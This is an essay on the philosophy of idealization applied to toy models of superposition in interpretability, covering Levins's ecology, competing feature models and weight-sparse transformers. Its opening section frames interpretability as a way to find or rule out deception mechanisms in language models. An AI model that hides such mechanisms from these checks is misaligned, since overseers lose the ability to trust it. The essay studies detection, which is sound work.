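The Galilean view particularly appeals to people who want guarantees about AI systems, because showing that a network contains no mechanism for deceiving people requires searching the whole network. Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a network will never "deliberately deceive", and they thought the most promising approach was to list every feature in it. They also warned against settling for accounts that work only on narrow kinds of text, since a safety claim has to hold for all inputs, including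 ones unlike the training data. A partial model may explain what it covers very well, but a harmful mechanism could be in the part it leaves out. Olah and colleagues likewise say that the most ambitious vision for the field requires analyzing the whole network.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, the known features are around 3% of the total, and finding no deceptive feature among them is weak evidence that the model has none. Still, Anthropic's stated goal for 2027, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems", can be met without a complete account of a model.

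Researchers who want a complete account could look for features in large networks directly, as Anthropic did, so the better argument for toy models is that they let us check the methods. We can only tell whether a method meant to find every feature has missed any if we test it on a network whose features we already know, and each increase in realism makes the test more relevant to language models. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* takes the path from the toy model to sparse autoencoders as an example to follow in its own search for guarantees, but warns that treating features as directions "may break down in more realistic settings".

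However, making a toy model more realistic can leave researchers without a known correct answer to check the network against. Zhao and colleagues used a single part of speech in their third language because, if the network had to learn grammar and meaning together, there would no longer be one correct pattern of similarities to compare it with.

### Intentions and records

This shows that some researchers hope to proceed by correction. That intention does not make a programme Galilean, and Schindler's reading of the Bohr case suggests how easily a historian can attribute it to scientists in hindsight. Schindler found no sign in Bohr's or Sommerfeld's publications that they saw themselves as removing idealizations. Sommerfeld introduced ellipses to fit the spectrum, but he kept the circles alongside them and even judged circles the most likely orbits. Luo and Chua add that Bohr had allowed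 for ellipses in 1913 and used circles because, with a single electron, the shape made no difference to the calculation. If interpretability produces a successful tool for language models, someone looking back could make its history seem an equally neat series of corrections.

A convincing record would therefore start with assumptions that researchers had marked for correction before anyone corrected them. Interpretability has a better record here than the one Schindler describes for atomic physics. Elhage and colleagues asked about dependent features in 2022, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* addressed the question in 2026.

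The old result should also reappear when researchers reduce the correction to zero, as Bohr's formula does when α is zero. Researchers can run this check on correlations between features, which can be weakened until they vanish, but not on the three toy languages, because no single setting can be adjusted to turn one into the next.

Predictions matter more than either. Sommerfeld's theory implied a particular fine structure for ionized helium, and Friedrich Paschen's measurements agreed with it in 1916, although later experimenters disputed their accuracy. By contrast, Olah and colleagues tried settings for their new toy model until its plots looked like those from the transformer. The resemblance shows that their explanation could be right, but the evidence would be stronger if they could use the same settings to predict something about another transformer that they had not looked at.

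A final test is whether later work starts from the corrected version. In 2026, researchers were still changing the 2022 network, some making it more realistic and others less.

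## The multiple-models view: incompatible partial models kept side by side

On the multiple-models view, it is unsurprising that researchers have changed the toy model in both directions. If no single model can serve every purpose well, even a mature science of neural networks will contain several incompatible models. The argument for this comes from ecology, where Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, asked how biologists could study species that compete, age and evolve all at once in a changing environment.

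The brute-force approach would be to copy nature faithfully, with perhaps 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of quantities to measure. Levins objected that some of the measurements would take a lifetime each and that even good computers could not solve the equations. Faster computers have weakened the second objection but not his third, that the solutions, even if found, "would have no meaning for us". The weights of a language model are similar, since they specify its computation exactly but people can't understand it by reading them.

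Biologists therefore have to simplify. They want models that are general, realistic and precise, but Levins argued that they cannot maximize all three at once, and he described three strategies that each give up one.

### Three models of predation

In the 1920s the mathematician Vito Volterra described N prey and P predators with two equations:

dN/dt = rN − aNP

dP/dt = baNP − mP

Prey multiply at rate r, predators catch them at a rate set by a, each catch adds b new predators on average, and predators die at rate m. Biologists who use these equations give up realism. Prey never run short of food, predators never get full, and nothing happens with a delay. In return, the equations give exact results for any predator and its prey. The populations cycle around a balance point, which is also their average over a cycle:

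N = m/(ab)  P = r/a

Suppose fishing now removes both species at rate δ. This turns r into r − δ and m into m + δ, so the average number of prey rises and the average number of predators falls. The result explains why sharks and other predators made up a larger share of the catch in Adriatic ports during the First World War, when there was less fishing.

The ecologist C. S. Holling gave up generality by measuring how small mammals feed on the cocoons of one insect, the European pine sawfly. An animal needs time to handle each item of food, so its daily intake levels off as prey become denser. In a formula Holling published the same year, the intake is aN/(1 + ahN), where a is the attack rate, N is the prey density and h is the handling time. This contradicts Volterra's equations, which imply that the same animal's intake keeps rising in proportion to prey density. If a is 1 and h is a tenth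 of a day, a predator eats 0.91 items a day at a prey density of 1, close to the 1 that Volterra's equations imply. At a density of 100, it eats 9.1 items a day by Holling's formula and 100 by Volterra's equations.

Levins and the ecologist Robert MacArthur preferred to give up precision. They assumed only that one quantity rises or falls with another, or that a curve bends one way. For predation, it might be enough to assume that predators multiply faster when prey are more numerous. Predators that suffer extra deaths then need more prey to keep their numbers steady, so killing some of both species raises the number of prey at the balance point. This result holds for both Volterra's and Holling's predators, but it doesn't show how large the increase is.

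A forester forecasting sawfly damage needs Holling's measurements, but they are of little use to someone studying how fishing affects predators in general. Neither has a reason to adopt the other's model, no matter how much computers improve.

Levins's list also includes a Galilean programme. He noted that the physicists who worked with Volterra's equations compared them to frictionless systems, and expected the places where nature departed from the theory to show where complications would be useful: "Starting with precision they hope to increase realism." A field can therefore keep several models even when some of its members intend to correct their own. If so, some researchers' wish for more realistic toy models is not evidence against the multiple-models view of interpretability as a whole.

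### Is the tradeoff real?

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that Levins was wrong. Plutynski (2006), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, quotes their definitions. A model is more general than another if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it takes account of more variables known to have an effect. It is precise if it gives point predictions. By these definitions, adding a variable can make a model more realistic without making it less general or precise. Their example was population growth with and without crowding, but predation also illustrates the point. Holling's formula becomes Volterra's when the handling time, h, is zero, so a model with handling time covers every case that Volterra's does, as well as others.

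Orzack and Sober also worried that if Levins were right, and models were built for different aims, each model would be judged only by its own standards and nobody could say which was best. They called this pluralism a temptation "to be resisted", and wanted scientists to compare models by their assumptions and fit to the data.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that he had never denied that the three virtues could increase together. He drew a graph with generality on one axis and realism on the other, and a boundary around the models available at the time. A model well inside the boundary can improve in both, but a model at the boundary can gain in one only by losing in the other. There is a single best model only if the boundary is a rectangle, with one corner that is highest in both generality and realism. Levins thought that anyone who believed this about biology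 would have to show it.

Levins also denied that zero is just another value a parameter can take. Even a tiny effect of crowding gives a population an equilibrium that it would otherwise lack. Predator-prey models support his point. Volterra's equations may mathematically be the special case in which the handling time, h, is zero, but in them the populations swing up and down by the same amount forever. With any handling time above zero, however short, the swings grow.

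Another of Levins's examples is awkward for the Galilean view because it shows that adding true detail can make a model less realistic. A model that says plants need nutrients is vague but true. Replacing "nutrients" with zinc and magnesium makes the model more specific, and plants do need both, but the model now seriously misrepresents how plants grow because it omits nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. A toy network could go wrong in the same way if researchers gave it one realistic kind of correlation between features and left out others that matter more.

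Whether scientists will always need several models depends on what causes the tradeoff. In *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, Odenbaugh (2003) defended Levins, arguing that Levins's thesis was about the practice of building models, where people's limitations are severe, and not only about the models' formal properties. Orzack disagreed, repeating in *What, If Anything, Is "The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology?"* that Levins's claim was "neither true nor normative".

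Weisberg looked for tradeoffs that do not depend on human limitations. *Qualitative Theory and Chemical Explanation* (Weisberg 2004) used a tradeoff between precision and generality to defend the chemist Roald Hoffmann's advice to use highly idealized models for understanding, even where more accurate ones exist. Matthewson and Weisberg's *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building* later distinguished three types of tradeoff. In the simplest case, a model that puts a predator's handling time between 0.05 and 0.2 days fits more possible predators than one that puts it between 0.09 and 0.11. Narrowing the range can only remove predators from the set, however much computing power is available.

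However, this tradeoff produces compatible models. The narrow range lies inside the broad one, so both can be true of the same animal. Contradictions arise when modellers give up realism and make false assumptions to keep a model manageable. The case for a permanent set of *incompatible* models therefore rests on human limitations after all, which Levins expected to last. He attributed the multiplicity of models partly to "a mind that can only cope with few variables at a time".

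If he was right, keeping several models is the rational policy. Better technology eases the tradeoffs and improves each model, but the models still balance them differently, so a scientist who kept only one would lose abilities that it could not replace. Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, adds that philosophers have focused on what models represent and missed many of the pragmatic tradeoffs. The tradeoff between experiment and applicability fits toy networks well. Researchers choose a toy network's features, which makes it easy to experiment on but hard to know how far the results apply to a language model, whose features nobody chose.

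### Five partial models of a network

Interpretability researchers use at least five partial models that seem to conflict. Two concern interference, and *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why features might share dimensions. "Marine biology" and "abstract algebra" rarely come up together, so a network can save space by storing them in the same dimensions, with overlap as a side effect. The days of the week may share dimensions because the network needs to represent how they are related, in which case the overlap carries information.

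Two more models concern the shape of features. Elhage and colleagues treated each feature as one direction. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. If the seven days are evenly spaced, "two days later" is a turn of about 103 degrees from any starting day.

The fifth model describes a network's weights, whereas most methods divide up its activations. Some researchers try to write the weights as a sum of simpler pieces, only a few of which matter for any one input.

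| Partial model | What it assumes | What it explains | Rival claim it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference is noise to filter out | Overlapping features are unrelated and rarely occur together | Why one neuron responds to a jumble of things | The network benefits from the overlap |
| Interference is useful signal | Overlapping features are related, so one is evidence about the other | Why related features point in similar directions | The network would do better without the overlap |
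| Features are single directions | One number, the distance along a direction, gives the strength of a feature | Why pushing activations along one direction can change the output in a predictable way | Some features need two or more dimensions |
| Features can be circles or higher-dimensional shapes | Some properties need several coordinates that vary together | How a network can represent the order of the days | Every feature is a single direction |
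| Mechanisms are parts of the weights | The weights are a sum of pieces, and each input needs only a few | How the network computes, as well as what it represents | Directions in the activations are the basic units |

### Contradictions and differences of scope

Overlap between features can be modeled as noise or as signal, and both models can be right about one network if they concern different features. Ivanov and colleagues imagine a network that stores five features in three dimensions, with rock, paper and scissors as a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails as an opposite pair on a line perpendicular to it. This arrangement reflects how the games work, but the toy model produces the same triangles and pairs from unrelated features. The shape alone therefore does not show whether the overlap means anything. To find out, researchers have to look at which features occur together and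 at what the rest of the network does with the overlap.

The two views contradict each other when they concern the same pair of features and the same task, because removing an overlap cannot both help and harm the network. They also conflict as general policies. A sparse autoencoder returns a list of separate features, so anyone who relies on the list alone treats all overlap as something to undo. Ivanov and colleagues object that this discards the geometry. They cite work in which changing whether a small Google model refuses requests meant removing 2,538 features, while "backup" features became active as others were suppressed. They take this to suggest that the behavior depends on features collectively.

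If the claim is that *every* feature is a single direction, one real circle refutes it. Counting the circle as two features, one for each coordinate, doesn't save the claim, because the two can't be present or absent independently, the way the toy model's features can. The coordinates are cos θ and sin θ, and their squares always add up to 1, so if one is zero, the other must be 1 or −1. Seven separate directions, one for each day, would fit better, but they leave out the order of the days. Someone who claims only that most features are single directions can accept the circles that Engels and colleagues describe, and any remaining disagreement is about how common such exceptions are.

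The fifth model describes a different object from the others. A piece of the weights may well read one direction in the activations and write to another, so both descriptions can be true of the same computation. Which description is more basic remains in dispute, and it isn't obvious that an experiment could settle that.

Veit distinguishes the claim that scientists need different models for different aspects of a phenomenon from the claim that they sometimes need several models for the same aspect. Most of the table supports only the first claim. Multiple-models idealization requires several incompatible models of the same aspect, as in Weisberg's example of weather forecasters who used three such models of the atmosphere.

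The days of the week show how interpretability could meet that requirement. An engineer who wants an alarm whenever a model is processing "Friday" might measure the activations along the Friday direction. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, so Thursday registers on the detector at about 62% of full strength. A threshold of 80% prevents these false alarms, and the engineer can treat the overlap as noise. A colleague who studies how the model calculates dates treats the same overlap as a sign that Thursday is next to Friday. The engineer's description of the days as separate directions with accidental overlap is false, and the engineer may know it, but it is easier to use and gives the right alarms, which would still be a reason to keep it if technology improved.

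### Opinions on pluralism

Philosophers have recently recommended something like the multiple-models view to interpretability researchers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticize the search for what they call the One True Decomposition, a single correct way to divide a network into parts. They quote researchers who hope to find "the true, disentangled features" or to carve networks "at their joints". They point out that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating one of these levels as the real one. A neuron's firing can be a simple event in an account of the brain and a complicated process in an account of ion channels.

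Williams and colleagues' main example from interpretability is *feature splitting*. A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder chooses how many features it will have. When that number is larger, one feature often splits into several more specific ones, and researchers have no principled way to choose between the results. Researchers usually see this as a defect in the method, but Williams and colleagues reply that it is a defect only if there is one correct set of features to find. They would judge a set by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behavior and intervene, and the best set for detecting deception may not be the best for controlling outputs. They acknowledge that some researchers already think this way.

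Feature splitting supports incompatible models less than it seems to, because a coarse list of features and a fine one can both be accurate, as a map of countries and a map of provinces can. Levins called such models "nested", and they do not contradict each other. The argument is also less convincing to someone who wants a guarantee against deception, since a useful list can still be incomplete.

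Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, by contrast, lean toward unification. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they draw on four traditions in the philosophy of science to list virtues that explanations of networks should have, and one of their recommendations is to look for *unifying* explanations. An account that covers many cases with a few principles is easier to refute than a separate account for each case, since a failure in any case counts against the whole account. This recommendation is compatible with their pluralism about the virtues, because researchers can judge explanations by several standards and still hope that one explanation will do well on all of them.

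### Rivals awaiting a winner

The models in the table may simply be competing hypotheses that a young field has not finished testing. The weather forecasters knew that all three of their models were false and had no plan to choose between them, whereas interpretability researchers disagree about facts. They can test whether a particular overlap helps a network, and they should drop whichever view fails in that case.

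A pluralist can reply that such tests are unlikely to produce one winner. If some overlaps help and others don't, researchers will keep both models and specify where each applies. This is plausible, but it concedes much of the objection, because models that apply to different cases are compatible and together form a single account with several parts. *Spectral Superposition* is already an attempt at such an account. It divides the activation space into subspaces so that only features that share a subspace can interfere, and it describes single directions, triangles and pairs in the same terms. So far Ivanov and colleagues have fully worked out the geometry only for the toy model. If the approach succeeds on language models, researchers will need fewer separate models, as one would expect if those models were rivals.

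A better reply is that some false models are useful without competing with one another. Plutynski gives an example from genetics. In a population of N animals with two copies of each gene, mutations that don't affect survival arise at a rate of 2Nu per generation, where u is the mutation rate. Each has a 1/(2N) chance of eventually spreading through the whole population. The product is u, so neutral mutations spread through the whole population at the rate at which they occur, whatever the population's size. Hardly any mutation is perfectly neutral, but biologists use this result as a baseline and infer natural selection when real genes depart from it. The baseline has to leave out selection to serve this purpose.

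A toy model with independent features could serve in the same way. If a language model's features overlap in a pattern that independent features would not produce, the difference suggests structure in the data. Researchers would then have a reason to keep the independence assumption in the toy model even after replacing it in other models. To count as pluralists in this sense, they would have to keep using the toy model for this comparison, not just cite it.

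### An excuse for failure

Orzack and Sober's worry is more serious in a field with few agreed tests, because a model's defenders can excuse any failure if they have enough purposes to choose from. Suppose a method misses half of a network's features. Its defenders can say it was never meant to be complete. If it then fails at prediction, they can say it was meant for understanding.

One protection is to fix the purpose before seeing the results, which also fixes the terms that count in Weisberg's measure of similarity. Another comes from Levins, who wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" and proposed looking for conclusions that several models share. If models with different false assumptions give the same result, which Levins called a *robust theorem*, that result probably does not depend on any one of those assumptions.

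Orzack and Sober objected that if every model in a set is false, the models' agreement proves nothing. Levins answered that the models share a common core, C, and differ in their other assumptions, V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on. If C implies a result when combined with V₁, with V₂, and with every other reasonable alternative, then C implies it alone. Nobody can list every alternative, but confidence in the result should grow as the assumptions become more varied. Researchers still need observations to show that the core is true.

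One result from the models of predation passes this test. If the core is that predators live on the prey and multiply faster when prey are plentiful, then killing both species at the same rate lowers the ratio of predators to prey at the balance point, whether or not the model includes handling time or crowding among the prey. The unchanging cycles are not robust, because they disappear when either is added. The exact thresholds in the toy model of superposition are not robust either, because they depend on the nonlinear function.

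Agreement can also mislead, as another of Levins's examples shows. Two quite different models implied that species that multiply faster have smaller average populations. One was the *logistic equation*, in which a population x grows towards a limit K:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

The other was a version of Volterra's equations with many species. Levins traced both results to an unintended effect of a high r, which also made populations crash faster when they were too large. Adding a steady loss to predators, −px, reverses the conclusion. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), so with K = 1,000 and p = 0.1 it is 500 when r is 0.2 and 800 when r is 0.5.

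The models in the table could share a hidden assumption of this kind. At least the first four depend on the assumption that a network's activations are made up of definite features. If that is wrong, their agreement about superposition is worth little. The weight-based approach is valuable here even if it is not the best description, because it does not have to start from the same assumption.

### Can a pluralist be a realist?

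By Weisberg's argument, keeping contradictory models of a network need not mean giving up on the truth about it. A false model can be accurate about part of its target, and a set of such models can convey more of the truth than any one of them. Levins took a similar position, writing that the conflict between models "is about method, not nature".

Realism should be easier to defend for neural networks than for forests. Everyone in this debate accepts that a network has one set of weights and performs one definite calculation on each input. They disagree about whether that calculation has one correct division into parts. In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. This is a realist view, although a network could contain more than one such explanation. Williams and colleagues reject a privileged division, but they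 still want decompositions to support interventions, and the result of an intervention doesn't depend on anybody's purposes. If one model implies that removing a certain direction will ruin a network's date arithmetic and another implies that it will make no difference, researchers can remove the direction and see which is right. A realist may keep using the model that was wrong, as the engineer does with the Friday detector, but can't rely on it for that prediction.

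## Objections to the choice itself: reversal, partial checks and simpler targets

The Galilean and multiple-models views differ on whether to expect researchers to correct their toy models or keep several uncorrected ones, but both assume that we know what correcting a toy model would involve. Knuuttila and Morgan object that philosophers usually picture correction as idealization in reverse, where a scientist removes or distorts some of the world's detail and later restores it. In practice, scientists often start with something simple, such as a piece of mathematics borrowed from another field, so there is no removed detail to restore.

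The toy model of superposition fits this description. Elhage and colleagues started with a small autoencoder and synthetic data, rather than stripping down a language model until only one weight matrix was left. The list of the toy model's simplifications comes from comparing the finished network with a transformer, so it isn't a record of steps that anyone could retrace.

### Four kinds of work

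Knuuttila and Morgan replace reversal with four processes, which they illustrate with examples from economics. One of these, *recomposing*, means adding causes that the model leaves out. These causes often depend on one another and on what the model already contains, so adding one can change the rest.

Correlated features have this effect in the example with two features and one dimension. Let p be the chance that each feature is active, and c the chance that one is active given that the other is. If the features are independent, c = p. Using the same round-number weights as before, the expected costs are

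opposite directions: cp/3

same direction: p/3 − cp/4

The two arrangements have equal loss when c = 4/7. Above that, storing both features in the same direction gives a lower loss, however rare the features are. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.8, the loss is 0.013 for the same direction and 0.027 for opposite directions. Adding enough correlation to the toy model therefore changes which arrangement is best, as well as the numbers.

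*Reformulating* means changing a model's mathematical form. Some assumptions are needed to make the mathematics work, and it is hard to say what they correspond to in the world. The toy model's loss compares a list of input features with a list of output features. A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, so it has no list of output features to compare. To make the toy model predict text, a researcher would have to replace the loss rather than add a term to it.

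*Concretizing* means giving an abstract concept a definite content. Economists use "utility" for whatever a person gains from a good. To compare medical treatments, they turned it into quality-adjusted life years, which score a year of life from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). This lets an administrator compare hip replacements with kidney dialysis, but it assumes that equal steps on the scale are equally valuable, which is doubtful.

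"Feature" also needs a new definition outside the toy model, because there a feature is just an entry in x, a list the researchers wrote. A language model comes with no such list, so researchers need a definition they can use to look for features. A feature could be a direction that a sparse autoencoder returns, a property that a person can name, or a neuron in some larger network. These definitions can disagree, since an autoencoder may return a direction that nobody can describe. How many features a language model has therefore depends on the definition, and the toy model offers little basis for choosing one.

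*Situating* means fitting a model to a particular case. Economists drew different versions of the supply-and-demand diagram for racehorses and for fish, which spoil. When they applied the diagram to labour, they had to rethink what unemployment was. Knuuttila and Morgan see no reason to expect one corrected version that works everywhere. If a toy model used the feature frequencies of one layer in a model trained on code, it would probably need different frequencies for a model trained on conversation.

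If they are right, researchers can't work through the inventory of simplifications one row at a time, and no network is "less idealized" than another in any exact sense. I don't think this refutes the Galilean view. McMullin required that the corrections succeed and that the model suggest them. Neither condition requires anyone to retrace how the model was built, and Bohr didn't build his from a complete description of the atom.

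### Entangled and unchecked distortions

Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, argues that in many successful models nobody can separate the accurate parts from the distorted ones. This is a more serious difficulty because philosophers often defend a false assumption by arguing that it distorts only what is irrelevant and that the accurate part of the model provides the explanation.

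One of his examples is a model of fluids in which point particles move along a hexagonal grid in six directions. When particles meet and their momenta cancel, they turn by 60 degrees. No real fluid works like this, yet the model reproduces many large-scale patterns of flow. In another example, physicists explain why water boils abruptly by assuming that it contains infinitely many particles, because in their equations any finite number gives a smooth change. The false assumption concerns the very process they want to explain. Luo and Chua dispute this example, citing work that shows a large but finite number is enough.

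The toy model's assumptions are also entangled. The loss from superposition is low for rare features (p²/3) because the features are both sparse and independent. Without independence the loss is cp/3, and c need not be small, so we can't call sparsity the accurate part of the model and independence a harmless distortion.

Rice still defends some of these models by appealing to *universality*, the fact that physically very different systems can behave alike on a large scale. To use this defence, an interpretability researcher would have to show that superposition appears across a broad class of networks and that language models belong to that class.

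Angela Potochnik, who also criticized the category of multiple-models idealization, holds that idealizations are rampant and unchecked. In a passage that Luo and Chua quote, she writes that for some idealizations, greater accuracy "is not taken to be a goal", and she thinks scientists make little effort to control the influence of idealizations. Her description fits some work on superposition, such as the 2026 study that made all features equally important for convenience, but not the work of Elhage and colleagues, who asked how realistic their toy models were.

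### Three weaker checks

Luo and Chua agree that scientists never restore a full representation of the target. They regard full restoration as an invented standard, since physicists can compare a model only with other models. Scientists can show that an idealized model is close enough, for some purpose, to a more realistic one, which may itself be idealized.

A language model's weights are a full representation, but researchers have to describe them in terms of features before comparing a toy model with them. That description is another model.

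The strictest of Luo and Chua's checks stays within one family of models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, assumes that molecules take up no room and don't attract each other. Van der Waals's equation adds a number for each:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here P is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, T is temperature and R is a constant. The constant a measures the attraction between molecules, and b measures the space they take up. Setting both to zero restores the ideal law, and their real values show where that law is accurate enough to use. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in 25 litres, the ideal law gives a pressure of 0.985 atmospheres and the corrected equation gives 0.981. In one litre, they give 24.6 and 22.1 atmospheres.

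To pass this check, a toy network needs a quantity that researchers can change gradually and then change back to recover the old result. The calculation with c has one. Setting c = p restores the loss of p²/3, and for rare features, opposite directions remain better than a shared one until c reaches 4/7. We would still need to know c for real features to tell whether the toy model is safe to use.

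When no such quantity exists, scientists can compare different families of models. The earliest exact descriptions of black holes assumed perfect symmetry and contained *singularities*, where the curvature of space and time becomes infinite. Physicists suspected that the symmetry was responsible, but they couldn't relax it gradually. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved theorems that did not need it. These theorems define a singularity as a path through space and time that ends and can't be extended. Luo and Chua argue that the concept is continuous despite the new definition, because both versions indicate gravitational collapse and a breakdown of prediction. The theorems assumed that a certain kind of surface forms around collapsing matter, and mathematicians later showed that such surfaces form under general conditions.

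For a toy network, this check requires finding the same phenomenon in a more realistic network that doesn't share the suspect assumption, and arguing that it is the same phenomenon. The argument is easy to get wrong. Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds 10,000 directions in a transformer layer with 1,000 dimensions. Some of them must overlap because the researcher chose to look for more directions than the layer has dimensions, so the overlap isn't evidence that the transformer uses superposition. Better evidence would be that the directions correspond to separate things the transformer uses, and that their overlap causes the kind of errors seen in the toy model.

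The remaining check is against measurement, and Luo and Chua want more than one successful prediction. As scientists refine a model, its errors should shrink across many kinds of measurement, and scientists should be able to use the pattern of the errors to see what to refine. An early calculation from Newton's law of gravitation gave only about half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit turns, and Alexis Clairaut accounted for the rest by carrying the same calculation one step further.

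The Ising model gained acceptance more slowly. Near the temperature above which pressure alone cannot liquefy a gas, the relation between pressure and volume depends on a number called δ. Older theories predicted 3, the Ising model gave about 5.2, and experiments suggested 4.2, so the Ising model was only slightly closer. Better calculations and experiments later brought its predictions and the measurements closer together, which was more persuasive evidence. With Bohr's model, physicists instead found discrepancies that no refinement removed.

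Researchers would have to use a toy network to predict some number for a language model before anyone measured it. They would then correct the toy network, check whether the error shrank, and repeat the test on other language models. The measurement should not assume what it is supposed to test. Researchers who count features with a sparse autoencoder have already assumed that features are directions, so the count can't test that assumption. They could instead measure how the language model's output changes when they remove something from the model.

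None of these checks shows whether the idealization is Galilean. Luo and Chua allow scientists to keep using the simple model after it passes the checks, if it is easier to use or explains more. Pluralists need the checks as much as Galileans do, to know which questions they can use each model to answer.

### Leaving the model alone

Minimalist idealization offers a third option, on which the toy model may already contain everything that matters: many sparse features, too few dimensions and a nonlinear function that removes small errors. If those are enough to explain superposition in language models, a version with attention and text would be harder to follow and explain nothing more. Minimalists still need evidence that the omitted factors make no difference. They also need a way to separate what matters from what doesn't, and Knuuttila and Morgan doubt that models can be divided so neatly.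 The minimalist view is more plausible as an explanation of why superposition occurs at all than of pentagons or thresholds, which depend on details that researchers chose for convenience.

### Changing the target

All these approaches keep the language model fixed and address only the toy model. Researchers can also change the language model, much as Galileo chose a medium with little resistance for his falling bodies. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did something similar at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, where they trained transformers with as little tangling as possible.

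Gao and colleagues started from the idea, also found in the work on toy models, that an ordinary network approximates a much larger one whose parts are separate. They tried to train something like the larger network directly. Ordinary networks are *dense*, meaning nearly all their weights are nonzero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They lowered the number kept over at least the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few input and output connections, which made the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

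The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

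In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. Much later in the network, an attention component uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.

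The circuit for counting nested brackets averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This small measurement check is more convincing than a tidy diagram because the researchers predicted the error from the circuit.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, partly because today's chips are designed to multiply dense matrices. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has simpler circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero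 weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published a year later, still lists this as a challenge.

The sparse models are not fully transparent either. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write short rules for when a single weight matters, and tested the rules on new text. One weight, for example, matters at the words "import" and "from". They found reliable rules for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model and for 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Most of the sampled weights in the sparse models still had no reliable rule, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what it computes.

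Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results but found evidence that the circuits do not reflect how the whole model does the tasks. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that freezing the rest of a network at its average is a weaker test than letting it vary as it normally would.

Even a perfectly understood sparse model would be of limited use if it didn't help us understand dense models, which are the ones people use. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the special training a downside that "we put up with because it makes the circuits really clean".

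To connect sparse and dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between them before each attention or neuron layer. They trained the pair so that a computation could begin in one model and finish in the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and used the bridges to apply the change to a four-layer dense model, which became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

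This shows that the dense model contains information matching the sparse model's signal and that changing it affects the output, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. The researchers trained the bridges to make such translations work, and two networks can exchange information at every layer while processing it differently in between.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) approaches the link by starting with a sparse model. The model has five layers, is trained on simple children's stories, and limits activity instead of connections, so that only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer can be active at once. Most of its neurons are easy to describe, which gives researchers a list of units to check against, much as in the toy model but with real sentences. When a dense layer was trained to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse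 neurons. The dense layer thus represented a larger, sparser one in superposition, as Elhage and colleagues suspected ordinary networks do. But this dense layer was trained to copy a sparse one, whereas an ordinary language model learns from text alone.

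## Do the toy model's results survive when its assumptions are relaxed?

Researchers have relaxed most of the assumptions about data in the toy model of superposition, and some of those about the task. The model's broadest result has held up much better than its more specific ones. The broad result is that networks store more features than they have dimensions when the features are rare. The specific results include the pentagons, the threshold of 4/7 and the picture of overlap as noise that a network tolerates and filters out.

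### Unequal features and other objectives

Elhage and colleagues tested one of the mildest changes themselves. When they made one of the pentagon's five features rarer, the pentagon stretched as the other features moved into some of that feature's space. Once the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution left it out and stored the remaining four as two opposite pairs, because that arrangement now had a lower loss than the pentagon.

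Changing the objective has a larger effect on the shapes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a quadratic toy model by Scherlis and colleagues in which features can share dimensions only if large values are common enough relative to typical ones. More exactly, the mean fourth power of a feature's value has to be more than three times the square of its mean square. For a feature that is active with probability p, and then takes a random value between −1 and 1, this ratio is

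(p/5) / (p/3)² = 9/(5p)

so sharing is possible when p is below 0.6. The closeness to 4/7 (about 0.57) is probably luck, but in both models features have to be fairly rare before sharing pays. The pentagons and pairs are less robust, since the quadratic model sometimes puts features into one large group instead.

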